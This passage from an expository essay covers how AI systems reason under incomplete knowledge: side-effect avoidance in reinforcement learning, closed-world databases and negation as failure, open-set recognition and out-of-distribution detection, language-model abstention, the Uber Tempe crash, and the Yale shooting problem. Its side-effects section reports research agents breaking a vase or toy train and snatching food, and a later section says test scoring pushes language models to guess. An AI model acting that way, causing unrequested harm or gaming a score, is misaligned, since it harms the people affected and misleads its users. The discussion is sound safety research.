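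Covariate shift also has no real counterpart to the labour of writing frame axioms. Logicians had to replace thousands of sentences about what actions leave unchanged, whereas a statistician can write "P(y|x) stays the same" in one line, but it is hard to know whether that line is true. In this respect, covariate shift is closer to Reiter's completeness assumption than to the technical frame problem that his axioms solved.

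### Vases and toy trains

In reinforcement learning, long lists of things to leave unchanged come back as part of the goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around it earns no extra reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might still short out a socket or damage the walls.

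A footnote in the paper says this "seems related to the frame problem", and later authors were more definite. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use "frame properties" for the things people forget to rule out when they write a reward function. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, explain that the frame problem involves an impractically long list of everything an action doesn't change, and that avoiding side effects involves a similar list of everything an agent shouldn't change.

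The lists are similar, but solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A robot with perfect frame axioms can prove that its route will break the vase and still take that route, because it has no reason to avoid the damage. Dennett's R1, by contrast, failed to predict that the bomb would come out with the wagon.

As with the inertia default, researchers looked for one general rule to replace the list. The simplest rule penalises any difference from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Shah and colleagues tested such a penalty in a small simulated room with a toy train running round a track, and the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place.

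Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a future task of putting flowers in the vase is worth 0.59 if it takes five steps, but nothing if the vase is broken. But this reward also gives the agent a reason to snatch food from somebody who is about to eat it, because eating the food would make future tasks involving it impossible.

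They fix this by comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. When outcomes are certain, each task counts for the smaller of its two values, so food that would have been eaten anyway is worth nothing to the robot. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in this case, and their robot avoided both side effects and interference in simple simulated worlds. The method still needs predictions of what happens by default, so it depends on having dealt with the original frame problem. Choosing the default policy can also be difficult. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box can do damage by suddenly stopping.

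Shah and colleagues instead inferred the missing preferences from the state of the room. If someone has been walking around and the vase is still intact, that person has probably been avoiding it. Their robot spared both the vase and the train. In another room, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that anyone cared about it, and the robot broke it.

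In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalised an agent for changing how well it could pursue a single, randomly generated goal. Surprisingly, this was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects that nobody had listed.

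## What goes wrong when a program treats whatever it cannot prove as false?

The inertia default lets a program assume that a fact stays true unless there is evidence that it changed. The closed-world assumption is close to a mirror image, because it lets a program assume that a statement is false unless it can prove it true. Reiter made this comparison in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). Like the inertia default, the closed-world assumption saves a great deal of writing, because nobody has to list everything that is false.

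### A timetable and an allergy list

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the assumption its formal definition. (The report became a book chapter the next year.) A basic fact applies a relation to named things, as in "flight AC203 connects Toronto and Vancouver", and contains no "or" or "not". For every basic fact P that doesn't follow from the database DB, we add "not P":

CWA(DB) = DB ∪ {¬P : P is a basic fact and DB ⊬ P}.

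The program then answers questions by ordinary deduction from the larger set. Under the open-world assumption, it uses DB alone, so a fact it can neither prove nor disprove stays unknown.

One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a table of four facts about who teaches whom. Two of the teachers teach a certain student. If we ask who doesn't teach that student, we expect the names of the other two. An open-world program returns no names, because the table doesn't rule out that the other two also teach the student. To get the expected answer, we would have to write a negative sentence for each of the 4 × 3 − 4 = 8 pairs missing from the table, but the closed-world assumption supplies all eight.

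The saving is much larger in a real database. If an airline flies 300 direct routes between 100 cities, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible routes, and no timetable lists the 9,600 without a direct flight. A traveller who finds no direct flight listed from Vancouver to Toulouse can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, because a scheduled flight exists only if the airline scheduled it, and the people who publish the timetable have the whole schedule. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, treat the timetable as the standard case in which the assumption is justified, since someone could in principle list all the absent connections too.

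The assumption requires complete knowledge, so it fails if even one fact is unknown. Reiter's 1978 paper gives an example in which nobody knows whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago. Leaving the route out doesn't express this, because the program would then conclude that the flight doesn't exist. The program treats any basic fact it can't prove as false, so it has no way to represent a fact as unknown.

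Suppose a hospital database lists each patient's allergies, and Ana's list is empty. The program concludes that Ana isn't allergic to penicillin. But an allergy, unlike a scheduled flight, exists whether or not anybody has entered it. The program reaches the same conclusion whether the list is empty because a test came back negative, because Ana said she had no allergies, or because nobody asked.

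How often this conclusion is wrong depends on how completely people fill in the list. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin. At one clinic, staff ask nearly everyone and record 98 of the 100 allergies. Of the 902 patients with no recorded allergy, 2 are allergic, or about 0.2%. The emergency department uses the same program, but its staff are in a hurry and record only 50 of the 100, so 50 of the 950 patients with no recorded allergy are allergic, or about 5.3%.

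The program and an empty list are the same in both places. But if x is an empty list and y is whether the patient is allergic, P(y|x) is almost 24 times higher in the emergency department. This is a distribution shift, and a classifier trained on the clinic's records would also underestimate the risk there.

Reiter wrote in 1977 that most applications justify assuming complete knowledge. That was perhaps reasonable for the airline schedules and parts inventories he had in mind.

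### A rash after two drugs

The assumption can also make a database inconsistent. Omar takes penicillin and codeine on the same day and gets a rash, so a doctor records that he is allergic to penicillin or to codeine. The program can't prove that he is allergic to penicillin, so it adds that he isn't. It can't prove that he is allergic to codeine either, so it adds that he isn't allergic to that. These three statements can't all be true.

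Reiter, who gave the abstract version of this example, didn't know of an exact test for which databases stay consistent under the closed-world assumption, but he proved that every consistent Horn database does. Each sentence in a Horn database can be written as a series of alternatives joined by "or", at most one of which lacks a "not". "If x is allergic to penicillin, then x is allergic to amoxicillin" qualifies because it amounts to "x is not allergic to penicillin, or x is allergic to amoxicillin". "P or Q" fails because both alternatives lack a "not".

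We can see why this works by comparing models, the ways the world could be that fit the database. Take two models of a Horn database and build a third world in which a basic fact is true only if it is true in both. Consider a rule "if A and B, then C". If A and B are true in the third world, they are true in both models, so C is true in both models and therefore in the third world. The third world obeys the rule too. (A sentence that rules out a combination of facts also survives, because any combination present in the third world would be present in both models.)

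If we do this with all the models at once, we get a single smallest model. The basic facts true in it are those true in every model, which are exactly the ones the program can prove. Every denial that the closed-world assumption adds is true in this model, so the denials can't produce a contradiction. But Omar's database has one model in which only P is true and another in which only Q is true. Neither fact is true in both models, and if both facts are false, so is the sentence "P or Q".

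In 1982 Jack Minker proposed a generalised closed-world assumption for such databases. It treats a basic fact as false only if the fact is false in every minimal model. P is true in one of Omar's minimal models and Q in the other, so the program treats neither as false. It still concludes that Omar is not allergic to aspirin, because no minimal model includes that allergy. A consistent Horn database has only one minimal model, so Minker's version gives the same results there as Reiter's. The drawback is that some questions no longer have a yes-or-no answer, though that seems right in Omar's case.

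Minker's repair doesn't help Ana, because her empty list causes no contradiction and neither version of the assumption reveals that something is missing. Recording negative test results doesn't help either. Reiter proved that purely negative sentences never affect the closed-world answers from a consistent Horn database. If a doctor adds "Ana is not allergic to penicillin" after a careful test, every answer stays the same, because the program already treated the allergy as false.

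Negative sentences are still useful when somebody updates the database. If a clerk later enters a penicillin allergy for Ana by mistake, the program can detect the conflict only if it has the negative result. Reiter concluded in 1978 that a program needs only positive knowledge to answer questions, but needs both positive and negative knowledge to protect the database from bad entries.

### Running five lines by hand

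To apply Reiter's definition directly, a program has to find out which facts it can't prove, and no procedure can do this for every logic program. Programmers had a practical substitute, negation as failure, before Reiter wrote his report. The program concludes "not P" if its search for a proof of P ends and every possible proof has failed. This is known as finite failure because the search must end. The Marseille developers of Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules, added negation as failure in 1975, according to *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017). *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) provided a logical justification for it.

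Here is a small program about penicillin:

1. patient(ana)
2. patient(omar)
3. allergic(omar)
4. unsafe(X) ← allergic(X)
5. give(X) ← patient(X), not unsafe(X)

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and X can be anyone. (A second test has by now shown that Omar's problem was the penicillin.)

Suppose we ask whether Ana can have penicillin by running the query give(ana). Only line 5 can produce that conclusion, so the program replaces X with ana and checks the line's two conditions. Line 1 proves patient(ana). To check "not unsafe(ana)", the program starts a separate search for a proof of unsafe(ana). Only line 4 could prove it, and that would require allergic(ana). The only recorded allergy is Omar's, so the search finds no proof. The program then treats "not unsafe(ana)" as true and answers yes. If we ask about Omar, lines 3 and 4 prove unsafe(omar), so line 5 fails and the answer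 is no.

Then a nurse adds a sixth line, allergic(ana). When we repeat the query about Ana, the search for unsafe(ana) succeeds and the answer changes to no. All five original lines are still there, but a conclusion that followed from them no longer holds.

### What the failed search proves

In ordinary logic the first answer was a mistake, because nothing in the five lines implies that Ana isn't allergic. Clark's justification is that a programmer who writes these lines implicitly means something stronger, which he called the completed database. To construct it, we collect all the lines that can establish a given relation, combine them into one "if" statement, and turn the "if" into "if and only if":

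- patient(x) ↔ x = ana ∨ x = omar
- allergic(x) ↔ x = omar
- unsafe(x) ↔ allergic(x)
- give(x) ↔ patient(x) ∧ ¬unsafe(x)

We also add that different names stand for different people. It now follows that Ana isn't allergic, because only Omar is and Ana isn't Omar. When the nurse adds the sixth line, the second sentence becomes allergic(x) ↔ x = omar ∨ x = ana. So we can explain the lost conclusion without giving up monotonic logic, because a new line in the program replaces a sentence in the completed database instead of adding one.

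Reiter's successor state axioms likewise assume that the listed causes of a change are the only ones, which is why they gave the wrong answer about the cat and the cup.

Clark showed that negation as failure is sound with respect to the completed database. If the search for a proof of P fails finitely, then "not P" follows from the completed database. In *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (1983), Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd proved the converse for programs made of Horn clauses, such as our lines 1 to 4. If the completed database implies that a basic fact is false, the search for a proof of that fact fails finitely.

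The match is less tidy for other programs, and Apt and Bol collect some awkward cases:

- The program "p if p" sends the search round in a circle, so it never establishes p or "not p". The completed version, p ↔ p, doesn't settle the matter either. Reiter's assumption does, because p has no proof and is therefore false.
- The program "p if not p" has the completed version p ↔ ¬p, which is a contradiction.
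- In the program "p if q; p if not q; q if q", the completed version implies p, because q must be either true or false. But the search gets stuck on q and never proves p.

Variables can also lead to wrong answers. Suppose a program has the fact that 0 is zero and the rule that x is positive if x is not zero. If we ask it whether 7 is positive, it fails to prove that 7 is zero and answers yes. If we ask whether anything is positive, it looks for something that is zero, finds 0, and answers no. Clark avoided this by applying negation as failure only to queries without variables. Apt and Bol note that most Prolog systems don't enforce the restriction.

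Even where the theorems apply, they are about the completed database, not the patient. If Ana has a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded, the sentence "x is allergic if and only if x is Omar" is false, and the program reasons correctly from it to recommend penicillin for her.

The programmer can at least choose which way the error goes. The rules "a book is available if it isn't borrowed" and "a book is borrowed if it isn't available" are equivalent in ordinary logic but not in Prolog. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, gives a library program with the second rule and no way to derive that anything is available, so Prolog concludes that the book is on loan. With the first rule and no recorded loans, it would conclude that the same book is available. A hospital could likewise write a rule that a drug is unsafe unless a program can prove it safe. The program would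 then withhold penicillin from Ana and from many people who could safely take it.

### Where circumscription gives the same result

Completing a relation is similar to circumscribing it, which means assuming that it holds only where the known facts require it to. Reiter proved in *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)* (1982) that circumscribing a relation P implies Clark's "if and only if" sentence for P, provided that no sentence, when written as alternatives joined by "or", contains more than one positive mention of P.

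In Reiter's example, block A is on the table and block B is on A. We would normally conclude that nothing is on B, but the two facts don't imply it. Completing the relation "on" gives

On(x, y) ↔ (x = A ∧ y = Table) ∨ (x = B ∧ y = A).

Since B is neither A nor the table, nothing is on B. To derive this by circumscription, someone has to find an expression to substitute into McCarthy's schema, and there is no general method for finding one. By Reiter's theorem, the right-hand side of the completed sentence always works for this class of facts. He suggested that a program reason with the completed sentence first and look for other substitutions only if it needs them.

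The methods give different results for Omar's original record, "penicillin or codeine". Reiter's closed-world assumption yields a contradiction. Circumscribing "allergic" yields the conclusion that Omar is allergic to exactly one of the two drugs, while Minker's version allows that he may be allergic to both. I would want a doctor to allow for that too, but a puzzle-solver might prefer circumscription's answer.

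### Telling "false" from "not known"

A program can treat "not allergic" and "not known to be allergic" differently only if its language has two ways to write "not". Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added classical negation, ¬, alongside negation as failure. A program needs positive grounds for ¬P, just as it does for P, whereas "not P" requires only that it has no grounds for P. We can now replace line 5 with two rules:

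- give(X) ← patient(X), ¬allergic(X)
- ask(X) ← patient(X), not allergic(X), not ¬allergic(X)

If Ana's record is empty, the program tells the staff to ask her whether she is allergic instead of recommending penicillin. After a negative test, someone adds ¬allergic(ana) and the program recommends the drug. Under Reiter's closed-world assumption, it would have recommended penicillin even without the negative test.

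Denecker and colleagues discuss a similar example by Gelfond and Lifschitz, in which a school awards scholarships. Students with high grades are eligible, and so are minority students with fair grades. Students whose grades are neither high nor fair are ineligible. The school interviews anyone whose eligibility it can't determine. Mary has high grades, so she is eligible. Brit belongs to a minority, but the school doesn't have her grades. David has fair grades and doesn't belong to a minority, a case the rules don't cover. The program selects both Brit and David for interview, Brit because her grades are missing and David because the policy is incomplete.

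But explicit negation brings back Minsky's difficulty with proving that no car is coming. A hospital that requires proof of every negative fact will spend a lot of time asking questions.

A compromise is to assume completeness only where there is a reason to. The hospital admits its own inpatients, so it can treat its list of them as complete while leaving allergies open. It can also close part of a relation:

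¬allergic(X) ← interviewed(X), not allergic(X).

With this rule, an empty list counts as evidence of no allergies only if a nurse has interviewed the patient about them. The closed-world assumption still saves most of the work of recording which allergies patients don't have, and the condition for relying on it is written where people can inspect it. The rule still fails if a nurse in the emergency department marks patients as interviewed without asking them anything.

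The Web Ontology Language, OWL, always takes the open-world reading. People use it to publish categories, relations and facts on the web, where nobody can guarantee that the combined data are complete. If an OWL ontology states that every patient has a doctor, and no doctor appears for Ana, a reasoning program infers that she has a doctor whom the data don't identify, rather than reporting a missing entry. That deduction is correct, but it is little use to an administrator looking for incomplete forms. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains OWL, published SHACL, a separate language for checking data against such requirements. A SHACL check can report Ana's missing doctor as an error.

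## Does a classifier limited to known categories make the closed-world assumption?

Most classifiers trained on photographs of cats, dogs and birds will give a photograph of a raccoon one of those three labels. Machine-learning researchers often call this a closed-world assumption, but Reiter's rule, which treats as false whatever a program can't prove, would give a different result. The program can't prove that the animal is a cat, a dog or a bird, so it would conclude that the animal is none of them.

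### How "closed world" changed its meaning

Computer-vision researchers took up the phrase while criticising their own tests. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues complained in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that almost all object-recognition experiments were "closed set", meaning that every category in the test had also appeared in training. A biologist may want a program to find one species of fish, but nobody can collect examples of everything else that might swim past the camera. They borrowed from two earlier researchers a play on Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families: the positive examples resemble one another, but every negative one differs from the category in its own way, just as each of McCarthy's unusable boats has its own fault.

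Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories / (testing categories + target categories)).

If a system is trained on 10 categories, has to recognise those 10, and is tested on 90 (including the original 10), the openness is 1 − √(20/100), or about 55%. If it is tested on only the original 10, the openness is zero.

Their paper mentions "closed world assumptions" but doesn't cite Reiter. Bendale and Boult don't cite him either in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015). They blamed the assumption's popularity on the habit of defining recognition as choosing the most likely category from a closed set. They wanted a system to flag unfamiliar objects, get labels for them from people, and add the new categories without retraining from scratch.

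Some later papers stretched the phrase further. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) keeps close to the earlier sense, a fixed and known set of categories. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase in the sense that Hodge and colleagues noted, a single distribution for training and test data, and cites two papers on image classification for it. For "open world" it cites "The Open World Assumption", a 2006 workshop contribution from people working on OWL, so the logicians' version was available in a source it cites. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model stays fixed once it is in use. In *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025), the phrase means that all categories and all data distributions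 are known and fixed.

These assumptions can fail separately. If a camera system trained on daytime images is used at night, the categories may stay the same while the distribution changes, so Sun's version holds and Yang's doesn't. If a hospital's records omit one allergy in fifty, both in the training data and later, the distribution hasn't changed, but Reiter's assumption is false because the records are incomplete. If travellers start asking an airline about different cities in summer, the distribution of questions changes, but the timetable is still complete, so Reiter's rule still gives the right answers.

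### Dividing up 100%

Most classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. For scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of category k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)].

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and bird are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, "cat" gets more than 99.99%.

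Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −5, −6 and −7 might indicate that the photograph looks like none of the three animals, but softmax turns them into the same 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the raccoon can't get a low probability for all three.

Softmax therefore builds in the assumption that every photograph shows exactly one of the listed animals. This is closer to a separate assumption of Reiter's, domain closure, under which the only things that exist are the ones the database names. If we tell a database that every photograph shows a cat, a dog or a bird, and then apply the closed-world rule to the raccoon, we get a contradiction, just as we did with Omar's allergy to "penicillin or codeine".

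A network comes closer to Reiter's rule if it gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each category. The usual function for this is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which depends only on that category's score, s. For scores of −5, −6 and −7, it gives about 0.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%, so the network can answer "no" to all three categories. *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) takes a similar approach, estimating the probability that an input belongs to each category without forcing the estimates to add up to 100%.

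The resemblance to Reiter's closed-world assumption is still loose. A database answers "no" to any question when it finds no proof of "yes", whereas a network answers "no" when the input falls on the "no" side of a boundary learned from examples. An unfamiliar input can fall on either side. A network trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs may well classify a raccoon as a dog.

Scheirer and colleagues called this problem open space risk, the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. Suppose a single measurement runs from 0 to 100, the known dogs lie between 4 and 5, and the classifier labels everything above 3 as a dog. If "near" means within 1 unit of a known dog, the region from 6 to 100 is open space, and the risk is 94/97, or about 97%. Adding a second boundary at 7 would reduce the "dog" region to 3 to 7, where only the unit from 6 to 7 is open space,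 and lower the risk to 25%.

Their own method adds a second boundary in this way. In a test with 88 categories, it and the two ordinary classifiers they compared it with all became less accurate as the task became more open. But even at the highest level of openness, 82%, their method wrongly accepted 8,129 fewer images than the ordinary linear classifier.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

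Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network becomes more confident, rather than less, as its inputs get further from the training data. These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Each unit follows one straight line for negative numbers and another for positive ones. A network of these units therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. Every score then changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories tie for the highest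 rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the top softmax probability approaches 100%.

In the earlier example, the three scores in the last region are 2α, α and 0, so the first category gets a probability of 66.5% when α = 1 and more than 99.99% when α = 10.

The theorem covers almost every starting input, provided that no two categories have scores with the same linear part in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues considered very weak. The argument also applies to separate yes-or-no outputs, because a score that keeps changing at a constant rate eventually gives a very confident "yes" or "no".

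An older design, the radial basis function network, does lose confidence far from its training data. Its scores depend on how close the input is to stored training examples, so they all shrink towards zero as the input moves away. If scores of 2, 1 and 0 shrink to 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the softmax probabilities become nearly equal, at about 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%.

The theorem has a serious limitation for photographs, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence in its top answer was 95% on new photographs of those ten kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers.

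They then retrained the network to give all ten categories equal probability on images of random noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. Confidence fell from 82.5% to 10%, an even split, on ordinary noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers. But it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of a hundred other kinds of things. Training on noise did little to lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar objects that look like familiar ones, such as our raccoon.

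### A learned test for abnormality

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data so that the system can decline to answer. A detector gives each input x a score S(x), and the system declines if the score is below a threshold. We can write the rule in McCarthy's style as "if the classifier returns k and x isn't abnormal, the system answers k."

In McCarthy's program, though, nothing is abnormal unless the known facts require it. A detector computes abnormality from the input itself, so it can flag a raccoon even if nobody has written a sentence about raccoons. This advantage over circumscription depends on the abnormality being visible in x. If a boat has a leak below the waterline, a detector given only a photograph of the deck can't detect it.

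Zhu and colleagues describe several ways to compute the score. The simplest uses the highest softmax probability. Others measure how far the input is from the training examples, usually by comparing the features the network extracts from each. A third approach is to collect unrelated images and train the network to be uncertain about them, in the hope that it will also be uncertain about unknowns outside that collection.

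Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Hein and colleagues' original network, using top softmax probability as the score, had an AUROC of 85% for telling images of its own categories from house numbers. But when they set the threshold so that 95% of known images passed, so did 78% of the house numbers.

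Even a much better detector can raise mostly false alarms if unknown inputs are rare. Suppose it passes 95% of known inputs and only 10% of unknown ones, and that 100 inputs in 100,000 are unknown. It rejects 90 of the unknown inputs and 4,995 of the known ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unknown inputs through.

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, warned against treating doubt as a sign of novelty, because "uncertain is not unknown" and unknown inputs need not produce uncertain predictions. Bendale and Boult discuss a simple classifier that illustrates this. It stores the average of each category and gives the highest score to the category with the nearest average. Suppose the average cat is at 0, the average dog is at 10, and the scores are minus half the squared distance. An animal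 at 5 gets 50% for each, although it may be an ordinary cat that looks a bit like a dog. An animal at 40 is far from both averages, but its scores are −800 for cat and −450 for dog, so softmax gives dog a probability of almost 100%.

Bendale and Boult proposed using scores that fall to zero with distance from the training data and rejecting any input whose best score is too low. They also pointed out that we can't make the probabilities add up to 100% when some categories are unknown, because we don't know how much of the total to leave for them. According to Boult and colleagues, adding a catch-all "other" category to the training data doesn't fix this, because its examples can't represent every kind of unknown.

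A detector's results can depend heavily on which unknowns someone tests it with. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested six detectors in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, using thresholds that let 95% of known images through. One detector, which measured distance from the training data, missed only 7% to 11% of the unknown images in three standard collections, but it missed 76.5% of a thousand ordinary photographs from the internet. Another caught all the random noise with one network design and missed more than 85% of it with a different design. These are old detectors, and newer ones may do better, but a low miss rate on several collections of unknowns still doesn't guarantee a low miss rate on another.

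### What a detector has to assume

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that, in general, no algorithm can detect every kind of unknown, because the detector has to learn from known inputs alone.

Unknown categories are difficult to reject when they overlap with known ones. A program that reads handwritten digits and should decline letters may be given a single vertical stroke, which could be the digit 1 or a lower-case l. If the stroke is equally common among digits and letters, the best guess depends on which are more common overall. The program should read the stroke as a digit if 10% of the inputs are letters, but decline it if 90% are. The training data contain no letters, so the program can't learn from them how common letters will be.

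Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could be both known and unknown. For one common type of network, they proved that detection in this setting is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images, so the result is of little practical help to an engineer with 50,000 examples. Fang and colleagues also found more favourable conditions, such as when the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They concluded that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

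Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought this picture too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They first strengthened the negative result by showing that, without further assumptions, detection can be impossible even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap and the algorithm can use any number of examples, with no limit set in advance. There is a gap between any two training examples, and the data do not determine whether inputs in that gap are known or unknown.

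They then showed how much an extra assumption can help. Suppose every unknown input is more than 0.1 away from every known one, and the known examples are at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any input within 0.1 of an example must be known, so the detector can accept everything from 0.1 to 0.5 and reject the rest. It will reject some known inputs at first, but it never accepts an unknown one, and each new example can only enlarge the region it accepts. If the known inputs also lie within a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri got similar results by assuming that there is no overlap and that the probabilities vary smoothly.

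The detector can't learn the distance of 0.1 from known examples, so somebody has to supply it. A gap of some size is plausible between house numbers and animals, but less plausible between raccoons and dogs, because a particular raccoon may look more like one breed of dog than two breeds look like each other. The assumption that there is a gap serves the same purpose as Reiter's claim that a list of causes is complete, and it can be false in the same way.

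### Language models that decline to answer

A language model also ends with softmax, but its categories are words and pieces of words, so it can produce "I don't know" without an extra category. The hard part is getting it to do so at the right times. Zhu and colleagues argue that a chatbot should decline to answer when it doesn't know, especially on medical or legal questions.

Declining to answer can reduce errors, as figures OpenAI published in September 2025 show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. It made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, but was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 out of every 48).

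If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that such scoring encourages models to guess. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so declining would be better.

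SimpleQA questions have answers, even if the model doesn't know them. AbstentionBench, also from 2025, includes questions that nobody can properly answer as asked, because the answer is unknown, or the question rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential. AbstentionBench tested 20 language models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Those models are now more than a year old, but the result shows that a model can get better at answering questions without getting better at recognising those it shouldn't answer.

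### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. It then labelled her as a bicycle, as "other", and as a bicycle again, but never as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design made no provision for pedestrians who did so.

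The software used the labels to predict where objects would go. It might predict that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane. It assigned no such path to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though they showed her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

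The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and this delay used up most of the remaining time. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

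Uber's classifier could label an object "other" and did so repeatedly, so it was not forced to choose among familiar objects. The failure came when the software treated an object it couldn't identify as stationary, applying the inertia default where it was dangerous. A detector that flags unknown inputs would have had the same problem if the software had then treated whatever was flagged as stationary.

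The software's treatment of pedestrians is closer to Reiter's closed-world assumption than softmax is. In effect, the software had a list of places where pedestrians cross the road and assumed they never crossed anywhere else.

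## What happens when the axioms or the data fit several models that disagree?

Omar's record, "allergic to penicillin or to codeine", had two minimal models, one for each allergy. McCarthy's 1980 paper on circumscription gives an even smaller example, where the only fact is that A is a block or B is a block. Substituting "x is A" into the circumscription schema gives "if A is a block, it is the only block", and substituting "x is B" gives the same result for B. Together with the original fact, these imply that either A is the only block or B is.

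Circumscription doesn't choose between models A and B, which seems right, since nothing we know favours either. It is more worrying if everyone knows which answer is correct and the program still can't choose.

### A gun that unloads itself

In 1986 Hanks and McDermott published a case of this kind, now known as the Yale shooting problem, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. They used it to test McCarthy's proposal to solve the frame problem by minimising abnormality. McDermott had helped to invent one of the other logics the paper criticised.

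In their story, somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person, whom later papers call Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive in the initial situation, S0.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact in that situation.

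No axiom mentions waiting, so we would expect waiting to change nothing. But two different stories fit the axioms:

| | Intended story | Rival story |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, unloaded |
| The only abnormality | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

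In the other model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Line 4 permits this if the wait counts as abnormal, and line 3 then has no effect because the gun isn't loaded when someone fires it.

Both stories are minimal because each has exactly one abnormality, and every story has at least one. In a story with none, Fred would still be alive and the gun still loaded after the wait. Someone would then shoot Fred with the loaded gun, which is abnormal by line 3.

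Fred could also die during the wait, but that story isn't minimal. Turner (1998) points out in *Causal Action Theories and Satisfiability Planning* that line 3 makes shooting with a loaded gun abnormal even if Fred is already dead. This story therefore has the intended story's abnormality plus another for the death during the wait.

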